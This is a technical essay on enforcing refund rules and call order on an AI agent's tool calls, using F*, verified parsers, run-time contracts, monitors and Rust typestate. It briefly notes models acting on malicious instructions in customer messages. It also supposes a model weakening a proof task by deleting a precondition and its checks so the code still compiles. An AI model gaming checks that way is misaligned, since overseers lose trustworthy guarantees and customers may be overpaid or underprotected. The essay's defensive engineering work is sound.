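The language a team already uses may decide whether it adopts Liquid Haskell. Researchers have built versions of refinement types for Java, C, JavaScript and Rust, but Gamboa and colleagues consider Liquid Haskell the most mature. A team whose host is written in TypeScript would have to move its refund code to Haskell or adopt a less mature tool. For a single refund limit, the SQL statement takes far less work. Moving is easier to justify when many handlers share the same access rules, as in STORM, because a forgotten check in any one of them could expose another customer's data.

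## F*: proofs about effects, input parsers and untrusted callers

Liquid types can only express conditions that a solver can decide, and the developer has to add the changing state of the payment records by hand. F\*, a programming language and proof assistant, allows much richer conditions and builds state into its types. Its best-known product is EverCrypt, a cryptographic library whose code now runs in Firefox and the Linux kernel.

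### Types that depend on values and state

A dependent type is a type that varies with a value. In F\*, `vec a n` is the type of lists with exactly `n` elements, so joining a `vec a m` to a `vec a n` gives a `vec a (m + n)`. A host can use the same feature to give each tool its own type of arguments:

```fstar
let args (t: tool) : Type =
  match t with
  | IssueRefund    -> charge_id & pos    // a charge ID and a positive integer
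  | NotifyCustomer -> refund_id

type tool_call = t: tool & args t
```

A `tool_call` is a pair in which the type of the second part depends on the value of the first. JSON Schema can express a similar rule with `oneOf`, but only for the incoming message. The F\* compiler also applies the rule to every host function that handles the call.

An effect is anything a function does besides returning a result, such as changing a record or writing to a file. F\* includes effects in a function's type, together with a precondition on the state before the call and a postcondition on what the call changes:

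```fstar
val issue_refund (c: charge_id) (amount: pos)
  : ST refund_id
    (requires fun s0 ->
       refundable s0 c /\ amount <= remaining s0 c)
    (ensures fun s0 id s1 ->
       remaining s1 c == remaining s0 c - amount /\
       (forall d. d <> c ==> remaining s1 d == remaining s0 d))
```

`s0` is the state before the refund, `s1` is the state after it, and `/\` means "and". The developer defines `refundable`, for instance as "the duplicate check has succeeded for this charge". If C2 has 4,999 cents remaining, a refund of 4,999 leaves 0, so a second identical refund fails to compile.

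The last line ensures that no other charge's balance changes. Without it, an implementation could refund C2 and also wipe out C1's balance. The compiler would also be unable to use any earlier fact about C1 after each refund.

F\* tries to prove such conditions with the SMT solver Z3. When Z3 fails, the programmer has to write lemmas that break the proof into smaller steps, as *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (2024) explains. Its example is a sorting function, which needs a lemma that the number of times an item occurs in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each. The lemma's proof is by induction on the first list. A refund host would need a similar lemma if it defined the remaining balance as the captured sum minus the total of a list of refunds.

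F\* can also distinguish facts that can become false from facts that can't. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) uses an F\* feature called Monotonic State, in which `witness` turns a fact about the current state into a token and `recall` recovers the fact in any later state. F\* accepts `witness` only for facts that no permitted change can make false. Which order C2 paid for is such a fact, but C2's remaining balance isn't, so a host that tried to save the balance as a token wouldn't compile. The developer still has to specify which changes are permitted, and F\* can't stop a colleague's separate program from making others.

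### Verified parsers

The host has to parse its input before any of these types apply. EverParse generates parsers from a description of a message format and uses F\* to verify them. Microsoft has deployed EverParse parsers in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines.

The developer describes the format in a language called 3D, which resembles C's type definitions. *3DGen* (2024) uses the options in a TCP packet as an example. An option is either a kind byte alone or a kind byte followed by a length byte and some data, so the value of one field determines the size of another. EverParse uses the description to generate a C function that checks whether a buffer contains a valid option. EverParse guarantees that the C code is memory-safe, has no undefined behavior and accepts exactly the specified format, but people still have to check that the description is right.

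A 3D description can also compare two fields, which JSON Schema cannot:

```c
typedef struct _REFUND {
  UINT32 remaining;
  UINT32 amount { 0 < amount && amount <= remaining };
} REFUND;
```

The host can fill in `remaining` from its own records before running the parser, so that the model supplies only `amount`. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) control access to a web service this way in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*. For each request, their program assembles a 75-byte buffer containing the user's role and permissions, a count of the user's recent requests, eight access rules and the request itself. An EverParse parser accepts the buffer only if the request count is below the limit and at least one rule allows the request. The role comes from the login session, so an attacker can't gain administrator access by claiming that role in the request.

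A 245-line description produced about 4,000 lines of verified C, and Z3 completed the proofs automatically. The proof covers every policy that the format can express, so an administrator can edit the rules without redoing the proof. This requires restricting the policy language, so a rule can't, for example, use a wildcard to cover a whole family of web addresses.

Iammongkol and colleagues prove that the parser enforces the policy, but they don't prove that the policy is secure. Similarly, a verified parser for refund requests would accept a well-formed request to refund C1 instead of C2.

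A typical tool host would gain less from EverParse than Hyper-V does. Most hosts use languages such as TypeScript or Python, which already prevent the memory errors that make C parsers dangerous. They also receive JSON, whereas 3D describes binary formats. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) is more relevant to tool calls because it applies verified parsing to CBOR, a binary format with a data model similar to JSON's, and to CDDL, a schema language for CBOR.

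### When the caller is unverified

The signature of `issue_refund` protects the shop only if F\* has checked the code that calls it. Compilers for proof languages normally erase preconditions after checking them, so an unverified caller could request any refund.

*Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a framework called SCIO\*, which converts the conditions at the boundary into run-time checks and proves that the checks are sufficient. The paper's main example is a small web server, verified in F\* to answer every request. The server passes each request to an unverified handler, along with a function `send` for replying to the browser. The proof that every request gets an answer relies on several assumptions about the handler, which SCIO\* enforces in two ways.

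| Assumption about the handler | How SCIO\* enforces it | Equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| It calls `send` only with a valid response, and only if nobody has answered yet | A contract checks before `send` runs | It calls `issue_refund` only for a refundable charge and within the balance |
| It reports success only if it has answered | A contract checks when the handler returns | It reports a complaint as resolved only after a refund |
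| It opens files only in one folder and doesn't write to the network itself | A monitor checks before each operation | It never contacts the payment company directly |

A contract is a precondition or postcondition that the program checks as it runs. One hostile handler in the study reports success without answering the browser. The contract turns that result into an error, and the server sends the browser an error page. Another handler tries to send the text "hello", which isn't a valid HTTP response, and the contract on `send` stops it.

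Contracts alone aren't enough because they run only when control passes between the server and the handler. If the handler read a password file and sent it to an attacker, a check when it returned would come too late. SCIO\* therefore makes the handler do all its input and output through a library whose monitor checks each operation against an access policy before carrying it out.

Both kinds of check can depend on past events. In principle the monitor keeps a complete log, but it would grow forever, so the developer can have the monitor keep a smaller summary instead. The web server's summary contains the files the handler has opened, the connections the program has written to and whether the current request has been answered. F\* requires a proof that the summary agrees with the full log on everything the checks use. A refund host could keep a set of charges that have passed the duplicate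 check, much like the stored witnesses behind its handles.

The developer also writes the run-time checks, and F\* verifies that each one implies the condition it replaces. For the web server, F\* proved three of the four implications automatically and needed help with the fourth. There are no checks on what the server passes to the handler, because F\* has already verified the server.

#### What the theorem says

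Let `P` be the verified program, `P↓` its compiled version with contracts, and `C` any unverified code of the right type. `C[P↓]` is the two linked together, with the monitor in place. The main theorem is:

```text
for every P and every C:   behaviors of C[P↓]  ⊆  ψ
```

A behavior is the list of input and output events in a complete run, together with the final result. `ψ` is the property that F\* verified for `P`, such as "every request gets a response". The proof is short because the checks wrap `C` to give it exactly the type `P` was verified against, so the postcondition of `P` applies to the whole program.

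By a second theorem, every unverified `C` has a counterpart at the level of the original source program that produces the same behaviors with every `P`, so compilation gives an attacker no new powers. The theorem still allows unverified code to learn from failed checks, because the web server has to continue after an error.

These results assume that the verified program starts first and calls the unverified code. If the unverified code starts first and uses the verified program as a library, the corresponding theorem guarantees only the access policy. That policy can still be useful, though. In one example by Andrici and colleagues, it forces the unverified program to log each operation before performing it.

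The theorems also assume that the unverified code always finishes and is written in a subset of F\* or in a small typed language that the framework translates into F\*. They cover only input and output as side effects, and they don't cover the final translation into OCaml, which the server runs in. They also depend on F\* itself being correct. In OCaml, the checks still blocked several attacks by hostile handlers, and a well-behaved handler served pages to a real browser.

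#### Shared memory and a wrapper for AI agents

SecRef\* extends the approach to programs that share memory with unverified code. Its example is an automatic grader that gives a student's function a list to sort. The grader labels the list as shareable, and F\* checks that only shareable data reaches the student's code. The grade stays private, so the student's function can't change it. After the function returns, a contract checks that the list is sorted and still contains the same values. A refund host needs this protection only if it runs model-written code in its own process, because a JSON tool call gives the model no access to the host's memory.

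Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026), in *Misquoted No More*, tackle the translation out of F\* with a framework called SEIO\*, and their running example is a wrapper for unverified AI agents:

```text
before ← read the file
run the agent on the file and the task
after  ← read the file again
if validate(before, task, after) then success else failure
```

They prove that whenever the wrapper reports success, the file's new contents are a valid result of the task according to `validate`. This still holds after translation into a small functional language, for any agent written in that language. The later steps, which turn the result into an executable through OCaml, are still unverified. The agents in their tests were short hand-written programs, not language models, and `validate` only checked that the file contained the text of the task.

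The property also covers only one file, so an agent that completed the task and then overwrote a different file would still pass unless the developer added a monitor like the one in SCIO\*. Andrici and colleagues want to connect the two frameworks, but limitations of F\* make this difficult.

### A language model as the unverified caller

Nobody can write a large language model in the small languages that these theorems cover, but the main SCIO\* theorem still applies to any finished conversation with one, however the model chose its replies. In such a conversation, the model made a finite number of tool calls, each after seeing certain results. A simple program with a fixed table of replies could have made the same calls, and the theorem covers every such program. This argument works if the model acts only through the host's tools and the host rejects any call it can't parse.

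For `issue_refund`, the contract would look roughly like this:

```fstar
let checked_refund c amount =
  if passed_duplicate_check c && amount <= current_balance c
  then issue_refund c amount
  else Error Contract_failure
```

This is the same run-time test that a smart constructor or a refinement type would require. The theorem adds a guarantee about the whole host. If F\* has verified that every refund follows a successful duplicate check on the same charge, a model can't break that rule, even if it has read malicious instructions in a customer's message or makes calls at random.

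The guarantee is strongest when the host runs the conversation, calling the model and handling its tool calls. A tool server is more like a library, because it waits for calls from someone else's agent. Its `issue_refund` would still check each call, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that every complaint gets an answer.

The host's log omits refunds that a colleague issues through another program, so the host still needs the database transaction.

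These guarantees don't make the model useful. The web server would satisfy its theorem even if its handler always failed, because an error page counts as a response. A refund host with a poor model could likewise answer every complaint with "We could not process your request" without breaking a rule. A developer can't fix this with a stronger postcondition, such as "every valid complaint ends in a refund", because no run-time check can force a model to make the right tool call. The host could issue the refund itself when the model fails, but it would then have to recognize a valid complaint without the model's help.

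### What proofs cost, and how AI is changing it

Verified software has historically needed far more proof than code. Iammongkol and colleagues report that the seL4 operating system kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. SMT solvers reduce this work, as the 245-line access policy shows, but developers still have to write lemmas and hints when the solver cannot find a proof.

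Language models can write many of these. In 2024, *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* studied whether a model, given the type of a missing F\* definition, could generate code that passes the type checker. Two years later, Andrici and colleagues regularly used Claude while building SEIO\*. Claude wrote around 80 of the project's more than 900 definitions, most of them complete proofs of lemmas that the researchers had stated. The longest were over 200 lines, and the researchers say these would have taken them much longer to write themselves.

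Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof if the checker is reliable, as with the proof that AI code completion wrote in Liquid Haskell. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes the proof checker as a small program that is itself verified. F\* fits that description less well because it relies on Z3 and doesn't keep a separate proof that a smaller program could check. A bug in F\* or Z3 could let a false proof through, and a model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to trigger such a bug than a person is.

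Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs.

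The proofs cover 239 of these tests' entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for inputs under 64 MB, they show the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Sources disagree about the size of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines. No person could read either amount, so confidence in the result has to come from the proof checker and from a person understanding what the proofs claim.

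A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a much more common kind of processor. The project combines AI models with expert guidance. Both projects verify compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The same approach could eventually cover the unverified steps between an F\* program and the executable that a host runs.

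#### Someone still has to write the specification

The property in Anthropic's project, that the program doesn't crash, is much easier to state than a refund rule. It means the same thing for an image decoder and a font library, so nobody had to explain what each library is for, and the existing tests supplied the entry points. A refund tool can refund the wrong charges without ever crashing, so somebody at the shop has to define `refundable` to rule that out.

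Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about agent software itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet answer "is this code correct?" As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but the refund example supports their argument.

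A team that couldn't justify weeks of proof work might now let a model prove that its code satisfies the seven-line signature of `issue_refund`. The team would have to keep control of that signature. A model that has trouble proving the balance rule could make the task easier by deleting `amount <= remaining s0 c` from the precondition, along with the checks in the callers that depended on it. Everything might still compile, and the change would look like a simplification.

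## Typestate in Rust: fixing the order of operations

The F\* signature of `issue_refund` uses a logical description of the payment records to require an earlier duplicate check. When only the order of the steps matters, a developer can often enforce it without proofs by giving a value a new type after each step and having an ordinary compiler check the types.

Typestate is a type discipline in which the operations allowed on a value depend on its state. A program can read an open file but not a closed one, yet an ordinary type checker accepts a read after `close` because the variable still has the type `File`. The idea dates from 1983, when Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* described a systems language designed at IBM. Strom and Yemini developed it in a 1986 paper, defining typestate as "a static invariant property of each variable name" at each point in the program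 (quoted in Liu and Shan, *Typestate Checking for Actionscript 3*, 2010). The compiler works out each variable's state on every line and rejects operations that the state doesn't allow.

A refund has four states:

```text
proposed --customer confirms--> confirmed --money sent--> executed --notice sent--> notified
```

Enforcing this order would cover condition 6 (the customer has confirmed) and condition 7 (the notice follows the refund and uses the ID it returned).

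### One type for each state

Rust has no built-in typestate, but programmers can imitate it by declaring a type for each state:

```rust
pub struct Proposed  { charge: DuplicateCharge }
pub struct Confirmed { charge: DuplicateCharge }
pub struct Executed  { refund_id: RefundId }
pub struct Notified  { refund_id: RefundId }

impl Proposed  { pub fn confirm(self) -> Confirmed { /* waits for the customer's click */ } }
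impl Confirmed { pub fn execute(self) -> Executed  { /* sends the money */ } }
impl Executed  { pub fn notify(self)  -> Notified  { /* sends the notice */ } }
```

The fields are private, so `confirm` acts as the smart constructor for `Confirmed`. To keep the example short, these methods don't handle failures, such as a customer who declines.

Suppose a developer forgets the confirmation:

```rust
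let proposed = Proposed::new(c2);
let executed = proposed.execute();
// error[E0599]: no method named `execute` found for struct `Proposed`
```

Only `Confirmed` has an `execute` method, so this program doesn't compile. Most typed languages could catch this mistake in the same way. Executing one refund twice is harder to catch:

```rust
let confirmed = proposed.confirm();
let first  = confirmed.execute();
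let second = confirmed.execute();
// error[E0382]: use of moved value: `confirmed`
```

Both calls have the right type. The second one fails because of ownership, Rust's rule that every value has exactly one owner at a time. A method that takes plain `self` becomes the new owner of the value. After the first call, the variable `confirmed` no longer owns anything, and the compiler rejects any further use of it. (A method that takes `&self` only borrows the value, and the caller keeps it.)

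Types like this are called affine, according to a reader's comment on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. A program may use each value of an affine type at most once, and Rust types are affine unless their author marks them as `Copy`. A developer can easily lose this guarantee by accident. If they add `Clone` to `Confirmed`, perhaps to make a test easier to write, then `confirmed.clone().execute()` followed by `confirmed.execute()` compiles and pays the customer twice.

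TypeScript has no ownership, so the old variable stays usable after the call. A TypeScript host can use one class per state to catch the missing confirmation, but its compiler will accept the double refund.

The underlying problem is aliasing, or having two references to the same object. If one part of a program closes a file, another part may still hold a reference whose type describes an open file. Strom's language did not give programmers direct control over pointers and other sources of aliases. *Law and Order for Typestate with Borrowing* (Saffrich, Nishida and Thiemann, 2024) explains that early typestate systems generally required a single reference to each object. Rust has ownership mainly for memory safety, and typestate is a useful side effect.

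### A file system that survives a power failure

*SquirrelFS* (LeBlanc, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses typestate for a harder ordering problem, keeping a file system intact when the power fails. Creating a file involves at least two writes. One fills in an inode, the record that describes the file. The other fills in a directory entry, which links a name to the inode. If the power fails when only the directory entry has reached storage, the name links to an inode that hasn't been filled in.

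The program therefore has to write the inode first. Because writes go to the processor's cache and may reach storage in a different order, the program must also flush the inode from the cache and then execute a fence, an instruction that makes it wait for the flush to finish.

SquirrelFS gives each object two typestates. The first records what the program has done to the object, such as `Free` or `Init`. The second records whether the latest change has reached storage, and its values are `Dirty`, `InFlight` and `Clean`. The function that links a name to an inode has roughly this signature:

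```rust
fn commit(entry: Dentry<Clean, Alloc>, inode: Inode<Clean, Init>)
    -> Dentry<Dirty, Committed>
```

If the developer forgets to initialize, flush or fence the inode, the inode has the wrong type and the program doesn't compile. This check needed no changes to the Rust compiler. The typestates take up no memory and add no work at run time.

Typestate can express the order of writes but not, for example, that two writes happen together or not at all. Many file systems get this all-or-nothing guarantee by keeping a journal of pending changes. For SquirrelFS, LeBlanc and colleagues instead adapted an older method, soft updates, which depends entirely on writing things in the right order. Few systems had adopted it because delayed writes from different operations came to depend on each other in complicated ways. SquirrelFS avoids this problem because it runs on persistent memory, which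 is fast enough for every operation to finish its writes before returning.

SquirrelFS has 7,500 lines of code and compiles in about 10 seconds. FSCQ, a file system with a full proof of correctness, takes about 11 hours to verify, and verified storage systems typically need 7 to 13 lines of proof for each line of code. In benchmarks against three other file systems, SquirrelFS was 8% and 13% faster than the next fastest on two workloads with many small writes, and within 10% of the fastest on two that mostly read.

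SquirrelFS is slower to start. Mounting a full 128 GB device takes about 30 seconds because SquirrelFS has to rebuild its indexes in ordinary memory. This is partly a result of using typestate, since LeBlanc and colleagues chose a simple storage layout that was easy to describe in types but slow to search without indexes.

#### What the compiler missed

LeBlanc and colleagues used three other kinds of checking, and each found bugs that the compiler couldn't.

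| Check | Example of a bug it found |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Renaming a file lowered its link count before clearing the old directory entry |
| Alloy, which searches a model of the design | After a crash during a rename, an invalid directory entry could reappear |
| Ordinary tests | Some writes used the wrong offset within a page |
| Chipmunk, which simulates crashes | One function flushed the wrong address |

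The compiler enforces whatever order the types describe, even if that order is wrong. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore modeled the design in Alloy, which searched every sequence of up to 30 steps with two operations and 10 stored objects. A refund host has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the shop should ask for confirmation after a fraud check and the developer puts the confirmation first, the types will enforce the wrong order in every handler.

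The compiler also doesn't check what happens inside each step. Chipmunk ran for about 24 hours and found no ordering bugs, but found four other crash bugs in unchecked code. Three were in the code that rebuilds the indexes, and the fourth was the wrong address in the table.

LeBlanc and colleagues report that they encountered typestate errors fairly rarely during development because they were already following the Alloy model. They had no equivalent file system without typestate to compare with. In their experience, SquirrelFS took more effort than a typical unverified system but far less than a verified one.

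#### Sets of unknown size

Before SquirrelFS deletes a file, it must clear the records that tie each of the file's pages to it. The number of pages varies from file to file, so the compiler can't track a separate typestate for each page, and no Rust type can express that all of them are clear. LeBlanc and colleagues first tried limiting each write to one page, which was far too slow, and checking at run time, which also slowed the system. They then gave a whole range of pages a single typestate and looped over the pages inside each step, which adds another piece of code that the compiler doesn't check.

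A refund for an order with several duplicate charges raises the same problem. A type `AllExecuted` could mark the end of the loop over those charges, but a loop that skipped the last one would still compile.

Refinement types can help when there are too many states to declare as separate types. *Dependent Typestates*, a tutorial for the Rust refinement type checker Flux, describes a hardware port whose pins can each be an input or an output. With 16 pins, there are 65,536 combinations. Flux connects the typestate to run-time values, so a formula can describe the mode of each pin.

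### Pins on a circuit board

Programmers of small devices already use typestate routinely. A general-purpose pin on a chip can read a voltage or set one, depending on its configuration. Rust Embedded's *Design Contracts* shows the same pin library written two ways. In the first, every function except the one that turns the pin on or off begins by checking the pin's configuration in the hardware, and returns an error if it is wrong. The function that sets the input mode, for instance, checks that the pin is on and that it is an input.

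The second version has a type for each configuration and none of these checks. Calling `set_bit` on an input pin doesn't compile, because only output pins have that function. To reconfigure a pin, the program must give up the old value and receive a new one.

*The type state pattern*, a page from the Comprehensive Rust course, notes that the pins can't be copied, so only one value can exist for each physical pin. It adds that many hardware libraries follow this pattern. *Typed Design Patterns for the Functional Era* (Crichton, 2023) gives a Raspberry Pi library as an example, and also mentions Rocket, a web framework that uses typestate for the stages of starting a server.

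Typestate suits the pins because the program starts with one value for each pin, and normally only the program changes a pin's configuration. Neither is true of a shop's charges.

### Typestate in a retailer's backend

Heuer (2026), in *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications*, applied typestate to business code much closer to a refund tool. For this bachelor's thesis at OTTO, a German online retailer, Heuer rewrote two components. One selects the discount that a customer sees on a product page. It originally did this in a 103-line function whose steps a developer could reorder without causing a compile-time error. The other component updates the status of returned orders.

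Heuer measured both components and found no meaningful difference in speed between the old and new code. Four experienced Rust developers at OTTO then compared the two versions in interviews.

All four developers found both components easier to test. In the old discount code, testing a single step meant mocking every database and service the whole function used. In the new code, a test can create the state just before a step and run only that step. Two developers saw a significant improvement in the discount component's protection against bugs, and two saw little change. All four saw an improvement in the returns component's protection.

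The main drawback is extra code. One step that used to take three lines now takes 11, most of them declarations. The states also depend on each other, so adding a field to one may mean changing those before and after it. One developer thought neither component justified the effort, because their steps mostly follow a straight line and typestate is more useful when there are many branches. Another replied that the technique is meant to force changes to neighboring states, since this makes developers think about the order. The returns team plans to adopt some of the changes, but less strictly.

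These are the opinions of four people, some of whom already knew the code. Heuer made other improvements at the same time, such as removing shared data that several functions could modify. The study didn't count bugs, so it can't show how many mistakes typestate prevents.

Heuer also rewrote a third component with a newtype that validates a product selection when the program creates it. This took few changes and improved almost every quality in the study. A team adding types to a tool host should probably start with newtypes like this one, and use typestate only for sequences where a step out of order would cost money.

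### How common ordering rules are

Most types don't need typestate. Jonathan Aldrich's talk *Corpus Studies & Formative Studies for PL Design* presents research on object protocols, which are rules about the order in which a program may call an object's methods. His example is Java's `FileReader`, which throws an exception if a program reads from it after closing it.

Aldrich and colleagues looked for such protocols in almost two million lines of popular open-source Java code. About 7.2% of types defined a protocol, and 13% of classes used a type that did. For comparison, only 2.5% of the types in Java's own library define type parameters, which let a programmer specify what a list contains, such as strings or numbers.

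The figures come from Java classes, and the share of agents' tools with an ordering rule could be quite different. A tool that looks up opening hours has no ordering rule. Tools that make payments, or send or delete things, seem more likely to have one, because they often need approval first.

### A refund without a notice

Typestate in Rust can prevent a notice from going out too early, but it can't ensure that the notice goes out at all:

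```rust
fn handle(confirmed: Confirmed) {
    let executed = confirmed.execute();
    log(&executed);
}   // the function ends, and nobody has called notify
```

This compiles because an affine type allows a program to use a value at most once, which includes not using it at all. The program drops the `Executed` value at the end of the function.

A linear type would prevent this, because a program must use each value of that type exactly once. *Linear Types in Vale and Mojo* (Ovadia, 2024) defines a linear object as one that can't just go out of scope, so the programmer must eventually destroy it in a specific way. Ovadia wants such types to replace comments such as a reminder to remove an entity's ID from a map before destroying the entity. If `Executed` were linear and `notify` were the only way to destroy it, `handle` wouldn't compile.

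Rust doesn't have linear types. It does have destructors, functions that run automatically when a value goes out of scope, and a destructor for `Executed` could send the notice. But the Rust Project's *Immobile types and guaranteed destructors* explains that Rust can't guarantee that a destructor runs, because any program may call `mem::forget`, which discards a value without running its destructor. The project has accepted a goal for 2026 and 2027 to let types opt out of being discarded this way, such as a database transaction that the program must either commit or roll back. It is still exploring designs for guaranteed destructors.

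Even a guaranteed destructor would be a limited solution, because a Rust destructor can't return an error to its caller if sending the refund notice fails. *Changing the rules of Rust*, by without.boats, distinguishes two meanings of "linear types", one in which the destructor always runs and one in which the program must take the value apart explicitly instead of relying on a destructor. The first is easier to add to Rust, and without.boats argues that it supports all the most compelling uses, but the second fits the refund notice better.

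Programmers can get part of the way there today. In *A Rust Design Pattern for Linear Types*, a thread on a Rust forum, a programmer presents a workaround based on continuations, which are functions that describe what to do next. For the refund, it could look like this:

```rust
pub fn refund_then(
    confirmed: Confirmed,
    finish: impl FnOnce(Executed) -> Notified,
) -> Notified
```

If `execute` is private, other code has to call `refund_then` and supply a function that turns an `Executed` into a `Notified`. Only `notify` creates a `Notified`, so the obvious way to write that function is to send the notice. But the function could also return a `Notified` left over from an earlier refund, which is the same kind of mismatch as using evidence about C1 to refund C2. It could also run forever, and a reply in the thread points out that linear types have this loophole too.

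No type can protect against a crash. If the server loses power just after the payment, the `Executed` value is lost, along with the obligation to send the notice. The host should record in its database that a notice is due, and a background job can send any that are outstanding. The simplest design for an agent is to have that job send every notice and to remove `notify_customer` from the model's tools, so that notices don't depend on the model calling it.

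### States known only at run time

The first version of `execute` always succeeds, but a real payment may not. The compiler can't know the outcome in advance, so the method has to return a value that covers every possibility, and the program has to find out which one occurred:

```rust
match confirmed.execute() {
    Outcome::Paid(executed)   => { executed.notify(); }
    Outcome::Refused(reason)  => report(reason),
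    Outcome::Unclear(pending) => check_later(pending),
}
```

Crichton's file example works the same way. Reading from a file returns either a file that the program can read again or one that has reached its end, and only the first has a `read` method.

A `match` in Rust must cover every case, so the program doesn't compile if the developer leaves out `Unclear`. That case arises when the connection fails before the payment company replies, so the host doesn't know whether the customer has the money. Trying again could pay the customer twice. The type `Pending` can rule this out by having no `execute` method, only one that checks the payment's status with the payment company. The program chooses the branch at run time, but the types still determine what each branch may do.

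In Heuer's study, the developers liked seeing all the outcomes in one list. Two objected to mixing technical failures with business outcomes, and Heuer recommends Rust's standard error type for failures the program can't recover from.

### Two values for one charge

Ownership applies to values in the program's memory, not to the things they represent. If two parts of the host each call `Proposed::new` for charge C2, they get two separate values. Each can be confirmed and executed once without breaking any rule, and the customer receives two refunds.

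SquirrelFS has the same risk, since two operations might change the same inode at once. It relies on Linux kernel locks to ensure that each inode has only one owner at a time. A refund host can get equivalent protection from a database rule that allows at most one open refund per charge.

Typestate also makes it harder to share a value. Saffrich and colleagues point out that typestate and borrowing are hard to combine, because a function that borrows an object may change its state. If `execute` only borrowed the refund, the caller would still have a variable of type `Confirmed` after the money was sent. In Rust, a method that changes the state therefore has to take ownership, which is awkward when several threads need the same refund. They can share it behind a lock, but then its type can't change, so each thread has to check the current state at run time.

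Changes can also come from outside the program. Slides from Tock, an operating system for small devices, describe a device queue that can fill when a program writes to it and has room again after the device transmits the data. Ordinary typestate can't model the second change, because no function call causes it, so the Tock developers added a separate kind of transition for changes that the hardware makes. Similarly, a colleague could refund C2 on another screen, so even a `Confirmed` value can be out of date.

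### Calls that arrive as separate messages

All the Rust examples so far run the steps inside one program. An agent's steps arrive as separate tool calls, perhaps minutes apart, so the compiler can't check their order.

*On the chemistry of typestate-oriented actors* (Crafa and Padovani, 2016) studies a similar problem with actors, program components that communicate only by sending messages. Its main example is a buffer that holds one item, so a program must alternate between inserting and removing. In the plain version, a second `insert` compiles, but the buffer silently discards it.

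In their solution, every reply contains a new reference to the buffer, with a type that fits the buffer's new state. After an `insert`, the sender receives a reference that accepts only `remove`. This works only if the sender uses each reference once. Scala, the language they use, can't check that at compile time, so they suggest a flag inside the reference that causes an error on a second use. Ensuring that a sender eventually sends every required message would again require linear types.

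Session types apply the idea to a whole conversation. A session type specifies which messages may pass through a channel and in what order. The two ends have matching types, so one sends where the other receives. If both programs compile, neither will send a message that the other isn't ready to receive. Crichton notes that session type libraries use mechanisms similar to typestate's.

When a language model is at one end of the interface, only the host has source code to check. The host could follow Crafa and Padovani and give the model a new handle after each step, valid only for the next step. But the model can reuse an old handle, and only a run-time check can reject that call.

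Between calls, the host stores the state of each refund in its database. When `issue_refund` arrives, the host has to recover a `Confirmed` value from that record. Simply loading the record isn't safe, because two simultaneous calls could produce two `Confirmed` values. As with the refundable balance, the host should check and change the state in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE refunds SET state = 'executing'
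WHERE id = 'P1' AND state = 'confirmed';
```

A function `claim` can run this statement and return a `Confirmed` only if it changed the row:

```rust
match refunds.claim(&args.proposal) {
    Some(confirmed) => report(confirmed.execute()),
    None => error("No confirmed refund with this ID is waiting."),
}
```

If the server crashes during the payment, the row stays at `executing`, and the host should treat it as `Pending` when it restarts.

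The compiler still ensures that no handler can call `execute` without a `Confirmed`, including handlers that other developers add later. But `claim` is now a smart constructor, and the order of the model's calls depends on the query inside it. If a developer writes `state = 'proposed'` in that query by mistake, the host will still compile and pay refunds that no customer has confirmed.

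## Enforcing call order and preconditions on a language model

The `claim` function checks the order of a refund's steps at the last moment, after the model has written its call. The host can also act earlier. It knows which state the refund is in, so before each of the model's turns it can offer only the tools that are legal in that state:

```ts
const legal = toolsFor(refund.state);           // "confirmed" gives [issue_refund]
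const call = await model.next(history, legal);

if (!legal.includes(call.name))
  return error(whyNot(call.name, refund.state)); // nothing has run yet
```

The host still needs the `if`, because a model may call a tool that it saw on an earlier turn. One reply may also contain two calls, and the first can change the state before the second runs. The host has to reject an invalid call before the tool has any effect, and the error should give the reason so that the model can try something else. This run-time check does the job of typestate, which a compiler can't do here because it can't check the model's calls.

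### A protocol built from a class

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library that works this way. The developer writes the agent as a class whose methods are its tools, and marks each method with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. In Concordat's notation, the shop's agent could look like this:

```python
class RefundAgent(Agent):
    final = {"notified", "declined"}

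    @tool(when="start", then={True: "duplicate", False: "declined"})
    def check_duplicate(self, charge_id: str) -> bool: ...

    @human(when="duplicate", approve="confirmed", reject="declined")
    def ask_customer(self, charge_id: str) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="confirmed", then="executed")
    def issue_refund(self, charge_id: str) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="executed", then="notified")
    def notify_customer(self, refund_id: str) -> str: ...
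```

The model can request a step marked `@human`, but the application supplies the function that determines the outcome. For the shop, that function could show the customer a button.

From the class, Concordat derives a protocol:

```text
P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

S   the states            s₀  the starting state
A   the actions           F   the final states
δ(s, a)   the states that action a may lead to from state s
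```

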